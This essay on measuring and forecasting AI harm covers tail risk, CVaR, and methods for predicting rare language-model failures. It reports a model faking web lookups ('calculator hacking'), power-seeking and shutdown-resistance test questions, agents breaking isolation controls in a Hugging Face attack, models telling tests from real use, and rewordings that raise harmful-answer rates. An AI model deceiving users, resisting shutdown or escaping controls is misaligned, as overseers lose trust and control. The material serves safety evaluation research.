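Many AI decisions have stakes too small for any mistake to be disastrous. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, and a bad spelling correction usually does less harm than that. We don't know what share of decisions are like this, but for these the average harm per decision is a good measure of risk. If no decision can do more than $10 of damage, and a test of a million independent decisions finds no harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of $0.00003 on expected harm per decision, or $3,000 a day for a system that makes 100 million decisions daily.

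Permissions and spending limits can similarly cap the harm from more important decisions. But an agent that can refund no more than $500 at a time could still lose $500 million over a million decisions if they shared a flaw. To truncate the tail of harm per event, the limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, for example by stopping all refunds once the daily total reaches $50,000.

Human review can stop harm from growing. If harm starts at one unit and doubles hourly, a check every four hours that always works keeps it from exceeding 16 units. If each check independently catches only 90% of problems, harm has no maximum. A failure has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each check, and it then grows sixteenfold before the next one. This gives a tail index of about 0.83 and an infinite mean. Checking hourly with the same catch rate would raise the index to 3.3, so checking more often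 can reduce the risk of extreme harm more than checking more carefully.

Large harms also tend to attract attention. In the two-hour row of the earlier table, people stop failures at a rate of 0.5 an hour. If this attention raises that rate by 0.001 for every unit of harm already done, the chance of exceeding 10,000 units falls from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 1.4 billion, and the mean falls from infinity to about 17 units. Attention would not limit harms that stay hidden however large they become, such as a slow leak of private data.

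Reversibility also limits harm. If an operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, deleting it does almost no harm, however large the other factors in the product are. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention, not detection or reversibility, can contain irreversible harm. But their proof assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action. That assumption fails at a bank that holds large transfers overnight for a second signature, because a person can cancel the transfer before the money leaves.

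The two cases of 2026 give mixed evidence on how well such limits work. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted far fewer images after X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January. X later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis. It still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke through the controls meant to isolate them, and a limit that the system can remove doesn't reliably cap harm.

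Even a reliable limit on the worst case doesn't limit the total harm. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Mylius says that losses of privacy and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

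## Can rare failures be forecast before release?

Developers can forecast how often some rare failures will happen, often to within a factor of ten, as long as people use the released model much as it was used in the test. Nearly all these forecasts predict only the number of failures of a chosen kind, not how bad each one will be, so they are of limited use for estimating expected harm.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in real use. A useful forecast would have to predict that success from the failures in testing.

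### From yes or no to a probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer the hundredth time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. Sampling one answer per query can't distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer from a 1 in a billion chance, because both queries will probably get a harmless answer.

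Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast behaviour that the test itself may never have produced. With natural logarithms, their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but it can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
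3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest the level that one in 100 reaches.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the level Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, where n is larger than m. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which must be a slip.)
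6. Convert the result back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

A straight line on this scale means that log p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be 2.67 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of about 1 in 460), 1.78 for one in 100,000 (about 1 in 60) and 1.19 for one in a million (about 1 in 15). A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

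The line is straight if the highest scores behave like the Gumbel family of extreme-value theory, which is why Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. The theory allows two other families, under which the line would bend. The researchers argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training, under which the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training effort rises. Searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

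The slope estimate is also imprecise because it uses only ten scores. Its standard error is at least about 30%, even if the line is perfectly straight. In the example, an error of that size would change the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 1 in 60 to either 1 in 25 or 1 in 185. The published forecasts have no error bars, which the paper leaves for later work.

### Forecasting requests for dangerous instructions

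Jones and colleagues first tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic, not of harmful answers in general.

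They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of n queries gets a single answer,

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

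For comparison, the researchers fitted a lognormal distribution to −log p, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average errors, converted from powers of ten into factors.

| | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, typical error | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
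| Behaviour frequency, typical error | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, typical error | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, where confusing one in a billion with one in a million makes little practical difference. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below 0.02.

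Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error in worst-query risk from about 100-fold to 22-fold. With only 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the Gumbel-tail method did no better than the lognormal fit. The lognormal fit barely improved with more data because most of the extra queries were ordinary and gave little information about the worst ones.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring harmful answers in general. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword for the topic. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though they extended only to 10,000 queries. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one query in the larger set did. That figure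 doesn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how often such warnings would be wrong.

The researchers also used the forecasts to predict whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the more dangerous query for the same money. The forecasts picked correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. The forecasts are accurate enough to spot a large difference in risk, but not to settle a close comparison.

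### Power-seeking answers

The second set of tests is closer to moral failure. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. One asked whether it would resist an update that required a temporary shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as legal assistant or sales agent. They generated about 100,000 system prompts by combining subjects, tones and levels of detail. The elicitation probability was the model's chance of choosing the misaligned option.

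The typical error in worst-query risk was about 1.15-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the lognormal fit. On questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 1.5-fold and 1.9-fold, respectively. These conditions are easier than the chemistry questions because a probability that is already fairly high has little room to grow. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

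It was harder to predict what share of system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned option. The Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of 11. The lognormal fit was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

The questions were hypothetical, and the paper warns that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations. For example, a model that says it would resist a shutdown might not do so. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the statistical method than for how often Claude would seize power.

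None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that billions of queries would require "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, but on such a plot a billion is three times as far from 1,000 as 100,000 is. They also found that when they chose between the cheap and expensive models, the method tended to overestimate the risk, and by more in longer forecasts.

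### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with no jailbreaks. They first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A smaller language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

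| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each give five harmful answers when sampled once per request. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gives them to more.

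Despite that reversal, Llama-3.1-8B could still be the less harmful model on average. The expected share of requests with a harmful answer after k samples is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all requests, where p is a request's elicitation probability. When k is 1, this is the average elicitation probability. Suppose one model has an elicitation probability of 10% on 5% of requests and zero on the rest, while a second has a probability of 1 in 5,000 on every request. After 10,000 samples, the first has answered 5% of requests harmfully and the second 86%. But with one answer per request, the first produces 25 times as many harmful answers. If Llama-3.1-8B's curve is lower at the first random sample, it is probably safer for one-off requests and less safe against someone who can try thousands of times.

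Counting a request whenever any of its 10,000 answers is judged harmful also makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would seem to give one for about 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% implies that the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. But other models word their refusals differently, and the judge may misread some of them more often. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

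### Importance sampling for rare answers

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by importance sampling, the weighting method that Uesato and colleagues applied to simulated agents. Here the answers come from a second source that gives harmful ones more often. If q(x) is the chance that the second source gives answer x, and p(x) the chance that the real model gives it, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

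(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the second source gives the same answers one time in five. Each harmful answer then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the second source, we would expect about 100 harmful answers, for an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the real model's rate. With 500 samples from the real model, we would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

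In the experiments, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, tested on 20 questions each with two models. The reduction was larger where bad answers were rarer.

As with the simulated agents, the estimate will usually be too low if the second source hardly ever produces a kind of harmful answer that the real model does give. A comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples can't detect this error when the probability being estimated is well below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

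Angell and colleagues then used it to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Another model, Grok-3, rephrased 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass safeguards. The rewording often changed the estimated probability by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst of the 25 versions. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that it is large. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a sample of 100 requests 100 times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

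A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the request is safe, and a forecast needs many wordings. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the risk in the other 70% well.

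This was an easier test than a product release because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the old one. The researchers also split the rewordings at random, so almost every request must have had versions in both sets, and the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of familiar requests. The formula can't predict a probability higher than any in the test. To do that, an evaluator would have to extend the curve as Jones and colleagues do, perhaps starting from elicitation probabilities measured by importance sampling.

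### Replaying real conversations

Both of those methods rely on queries written for a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how close the forecast was.

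The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of category and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and if they stay so from one model to the next, even a naive forecast will correlate well with the outcome. Williams and colleagues tried the simplest such forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall.

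The simulation did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating a forecast of no change in 8 of them. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all of them. The simulation's predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall are better evidence. For rates that changed that much, it got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

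The forecast for GPT-5.4 was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, according to Williams and colleagues, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering might fix much of the problem.

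Calculator hacking is a small deception, and one of the few behaviours in these studies that clearly resembles a moral failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that model's release. They set the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations, the same rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was below this limit, but the actual rate was nearly 12 times the limit. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it.

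At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below the limit would occur about 3,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, much as in importance sampling, but haven't yet tried this.

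Replaying real conversations also makes the model less likely to detect a test and behave better because of it. A detector based on GPT-5.2, asked to tell tests from real use, labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original records and a matching copy of the code. When a model then tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions looked realistic to that model, but it doesn't show that the forecasts of harmful actions were accurate.

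OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its safety reviews before release, alongside targeted tests and attempts to provoke failures. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. An outside evaluator using these forecasts to choose the better-behaved of two models would be right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and so would still often pick the worse one.

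### Severity thresholds for runaway output

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does include severity. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates the chance that the severity of a response exceeds a given level, which is one point on the survival function of severity. But the paper measures runaway output, meaning answers that run to at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or repeat themselves almost completely. Such output wastes computing time and money, but it isn't a moral failure, and we can't infer from an answer's length whether it harmed anyone.

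RARETRAP reaches rare events in steps. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then varies those prompts, accepting only variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until it has 1,000 again. Each repetition moves the threshold to a level that only a tenth of the previous group reached. For the model Qwen3-14B, 10% of answers exceeded 330 tokens and 1% exceeded 562. Of the prompts in the last group, 39.4% led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimated probability is

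0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.00394.

This took 2,800 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have found about 11 such answers, so the gain for this model is modest. The gain is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 random prompts would have found only one or two. In four comparisons, the average estimates agreed with those from random testing, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

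The intermediate thresholds also allow a direct test of extrapolation. The table covers four models that received prompts from the same source. Its last column shows what an evaluator would predict by drawing a power law through the 10% and 1% levels.

| Model | Length exceeded by 10% of answers | Length exceeded by 1% | Chance of 20,000 tokens or more, RARETRAP | The same, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
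| Nemotron Nano 9B | 637 | 1,267 | 1 in 108 | 1 in 1 million |
| Qwen3-14B | 330 | 562 | 1 in 254 | 1 in 500 million |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2,035 | 3,652 | 1 in 763 | 1 in 81,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 878 | 1,719 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 450,000 |

Even the power law, which has a heavy tail, underestimates the chance of runaway output by a factor of between about 100 and 2 million. A likely reason is that ordinary long answers and runaway ones have different causes. A model normally stops when it has finished its answer, but one caught in a loop may continue until it reaches the limit. Runaway answers behave like the dragon-kings discussed earlier, and the lengths of normal answers are little help in predicting them. The straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues could fail in the same way for a harmful behaviour that has its own mechanism.

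Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are strings of 40 word fragments, picked by a random procedure based on a small model's vocabulary, and they don't resemble ordinary requests. Phi-4-reasoning produced runaway answers to all 200 prompts it received. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60.

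### From frequency to harm

Even a developer who perfectly forecast how often failures in all 20 of OpenAI's categories occur would know little about total expected harm, which also depends on severity. Suppose each case of calculator hacking does 1 unit of harm. A failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would do more total harm than calculator hacking if each case did over 3,520 units.

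Severity can also vary widely within one category. Jones and colleagues count a harmful sentence as the same event whether the reader is a curious student or someone with a laboratory and a plan to do harm. A higher elicitation probability makes a bad answer more likely but no worse. Since a probability can't exceed 1, its distribution can't have a heavy tail, even if the resulting harm does. RARETRAP could in principle use a measure of harm instead of length, but someone would first have to build a measure without a low maximum.

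The forecasts also apply only to queries like the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they point out that attackers may adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept changing the system prompt and other settings. Using more recent conversations might improve the forecasts, but those conversations can't include uses that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

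For example, a method that replays old conversations one reply at a time could not have forecast the attack on Hugging Face, however many conversations it used. The attack depended on agents communicating with one another.

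## Should mean harm be replaced as the measure of safety?

Mean harm is the right measure for harms that add up, as long as the evaluator knows the whole distribution. Usually she doesn't know the tail. Switching to a tail measure such as CVaR, the average harm in the worst cases, won't help, because CVaR depends even more on events she hasn't seen. If a single failure could do irreversible damage, limiting the possible harm is more reliable than estimating it.

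### The case for the mean

If harms add up, the expected total harm from N decisions is N times the mean, even when failures are correlated. Systems G and H from the earlier section therefore have the same expected total, although one fails at random and the other has all its failures on one day. A VaR or a CVaR generally isn't enough to calculate that total. Using the mean also doesn't require choosing what percentage of cases counts as the tail.

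A tail measure can miss frequent small harms. System E did 1 unit of harm in 10% of decisions, and system F did 5 units in 1%. By CVaR at 99%, E looks five times safer. But if each makes 100 million independent decisions a day, E does about 10 million units of harm daily, twice as much as F, and each total typically varies by only a few thousand units from day to day. If E did 1 unit of harm in every decision, its CVaR at 99% would still be 1, although it would do 20 times as much harm as F.

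A company could halve its mean harm per decision without preventing any harm, by adding as many harmless decisions as it already makes. The same additions would also lower CVaR when failures make up a smaller share of decisions than the chosen tail, so an evaluator should look at total harm as well.

The average harm that a tester observes is still unreliable, because it usually leaves out the disasters. But the error is in the estimate rather than in the mean itself, and a CVaR calculated from the same test would be wrong for the same reason.

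### When nobody can undo the harm

Multiplying the mean by the number of decisions assumes that the system keeps running unchanged, but people repair systems that do visible damage. Suppose each developer repairs their system once it has done 300,000 units of harm. A reaches that total in 3 days. B's small failures alone would take 30 days, and there is a 26% chance that the disaster comes first. B's expected total harm is therefore about 26 million units, or 87 times A's, compared with 10 times if neither system were ever repaired.

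That figure of 26 million is also a mean, taken over the system's whole life instead of over single decisions. So the possibility of correction is a reason to average over the system's life rather than replace the mean. The objection to using a mean is stronger when a failure prevents any later correction, as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would. An evaluator could in principle include everything lost afterwards in the severity, but nobody knows how to put a number on it.

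In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change and the system starts to behave badly, developers can retrain it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

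Christiano gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

The average shortfall per decision shrinks like ρk/√T, so it eventually becomes negligible. But if the worst decision could do 1,000 times as much damage, reaching the same average would take a million times as many decisions. If the damage has no limit, the formula gives no guarantee. The guarantee has also been proven only for learning problems with convex losses, a simple class, though Christiano offers informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

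System H shows why k matters. Each of its failures does only 1 unit of harm, but its flaw can cause 100 million failures in a day, so H is a high-stakes system if retraining takes a week. Christiano also requires that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources from people. The attack on Hugging Face suggests this condition is hard to meet, since OpenAI took a week to begin containment.

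A low-stakes situation can still end badly. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards slow every large change, and things get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Average performance is the right target in that world, but only if someone can judge each step correctly. He treats "handling catastrophes" as the other half of the problem of making AI do what people intend, and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it.

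### Are a million deaths at once worse than a million separate deaths?

Many people feel that a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Economists call a version of this view "catastrophe aversion." *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) treats a catastrophic risk as one with a wider spread of possible losses around the same mean. Someone who is averse to catastrophe would prefer one certain death to a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths, although both have an expected toll of one death.

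Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this attitude conflicts with a common idea of fairness. A two-person case shows why. Under one plan, Ann dies for certain and Ben is safe. Under another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both plans have one expected death, but the second shares the risk equally. It leads to no deaths with a probability of 25%, one with 50% and two with 25%. If society prefers the second plan, and values outcomes only by the number of deaths, with u(n) as the value of n deaths, then

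¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1), so u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

Society must then prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. That is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe can be avoided if the risks need not be independent. A fair coin could decide which of two people dies, giving each a 50% risk and causing exactly one death. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's result assumes independence, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. They work out when more equity and more correlation between two risks make a situation more catastrophic. The coin toss gives both people the same risk, but one still dies and the other doesn't. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of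 Public Risks*, distinguish fairness in how people come to face a risk from fairness in who ends up dying.

Independence fails for AI systems with shared flaws. If a million people use G and another million use H, every user runs the same risk, so only an attitude to catastrophe, and not equity, could give a reason to prefer one system to the other.

The evidence on whether people are averse to catastrophe is mixed. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent risk of 1/N for each of them. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion. But the independent risks lead to no deaths 37% of the time, one death 37% of the time and three or more only 8% of the time, so the answers are weak evidence of attitudes to a million deaths. Rheinberger and Treich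 later reviewed studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

Surveys can't settle what society ought to prefer. A million deaths in one event would overwhelm hospitals, wipe out whole communities and perhaps bring down a government. An evaluator can add these further harms to the severity and still use the mean. She is averse to catastrophe in the strict sense only if she also counts each death as worse because others died in the same event. If she counts a million simultaneous deaths double, she should accept almost 2 million separate deaths to prevent them. That would be hard to justify to the additional people who would die, so the argument for going beyond the mean is weak here. Extinction is different because it also prevents all future lives, but she could add that loss to the severity too.

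### The dismal theorem

An expected loss can also be infinite, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under what he called the dismal theorem, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to guarantee one more unit in a future that might be catastrophic.

The argument starts from the premise that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Under a standard utility function, each halving of consumption might make an extra unit four times as valuable. With limited data, nobody knows exactly how variable future growth is. Even if growth follows a bell curve, averaging over the curve's possible widths gives a distribution with power-law tails. The chance that consumption halves n times then falls only as a power of n, while the value of an extra unit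 grows as 4^n. If the chance is proportional to n^-4, for example, it drops by a factor of 16 between 10 and 20 halvings, while the value of an extra unit rises about a millionfold. Because the value rises so much faster than the chance falls, the expected value of an extra unit has no limit. More data makes the extreme cases less likely but never removes the power law.

William Nordhaus replied to Weitzman in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that the value of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepts that must also accept unlimited sacrifices to remove a tiny chance of extinction by an asteroid, which nobody does. Weitzman avoided the infinite result by adding a parameter that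 works like a value for the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

Nordhaus's objection to an infinite expected loss is convincing, but a large finite loss with an unknown ceiling can still dominate the calculation. For AI, the theorem therefore shows that assumptions about the worst cases can decide the estimate of expected harm, as they did in the estimates of deaths in war. It doesn't prove that expected harm is infinite.

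Other critics of expected utility complain that it justifies too little sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that maximising expected utility limits what society may sacrifice for this purpose, and that the limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. If the worst outcome would destroy everything of value and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the limit is 0.1% of that value. Whether expected utility seems to demand too much or too little depends largely on whether the possible loss has a maximum.

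### What an infinite mean does to other measures

Switching to CVaR can't avoid an infinite mean. For any level p, the mean splits into two parts:

mean = p × (average harm in the mildest share p of cases) + (1 − p) × CVaR_p.

The first average can't exceed the VaR, so it is finite. If the mean is infinite, the CVaR must be too.

An infinite mean can also defeat diversification. Suppose a city splits its work equally among n independent AI suppliers instead of using one, and each supplier's failures do 1/n as much harm. With a power-law tail, a very large total nearly always comes from one supplier. That supplier's failure must be n times as extreme to do the same damage, but n suppliers could have one. With a tail index of alpha, the chance of a very large loss changes by a factor of

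n × n^(−alpha) = n^(1 − alpha).

With 100 suppliers, such a loss is a tenth as likely if alpha is 1.5, equally likely if alpha is 1, and 2.5 times as likely if alpha is 0.8. This explains the earlier finding that combining lines of business can raise a bank's VaR.

A ceiling on harm limits the effect. If each supplier handles a hundredth of the work, no single failure can do more than a hundredth of the maximum damage, so splitting the work still protects the city against the worst losses. That protection depends on the suppliers failing independently, and they may not if they all use the same foundation model.

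### Reporting failure rate and severity separately

An evaluator without a reliable tail estimate can still report what she knows. After a typical test of a million decisions by B, she could report 100 failures, each causing 1 unit of harm. Using the rule of three, she could also say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 decisions per million cause more than 1 unit of harm. This is more useful than a mean of 0.0001 because it shows how often larger failures could still occur, given her evidence.

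Others can then combine her result with their own limits on harm. If a customer's controls cap the harm from any failure at 1,000 units, the larger failures add at most 0.003 units to the mean harm per decision.

Separate figures for how often systems fail and how severely may not show which of two systems is safer, because one may fail less often and the other less severely. Someone still has to decide which matters more. The evaluator also has to grade every failure on a scale that goes high enough to distinguish the worst failures from less serious ones, which few existing benchmarks do.

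### Training a model on its worst answers

Developers can use CVaR in training even if they can't estimate the far tail. Language models usually go through a stage in which a second model scores their answers, and training raises the average score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead raise the average score of each prompt's worst answers. They rely on a formula for CVaR that doesn't require anyone to find the VaR first. Written for harm, it is

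CVaR_p = min over t of [ t + E(max(X − t, 0)) / (1 − p) ].

For system B at the 99.95% level, the minimum is at t = 0 and equals 0.0101 / 0.0005, or about 20, which matches the CVaR found earlier. During training, a small network learns the best t for each prompt, while the language model learns to improve the answers whose harm exceeds t.

The usual method needs a separate model for each choice of tail. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the choice as a setting, so a hospital could choose more caution than a novelist. The table compares this model with models trained for a fixed tail. The harmlessness scores come from an automated judge of harmful answers, and the review scores measure how positive a generated film review is. Higher is better for both.

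| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% of answers | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

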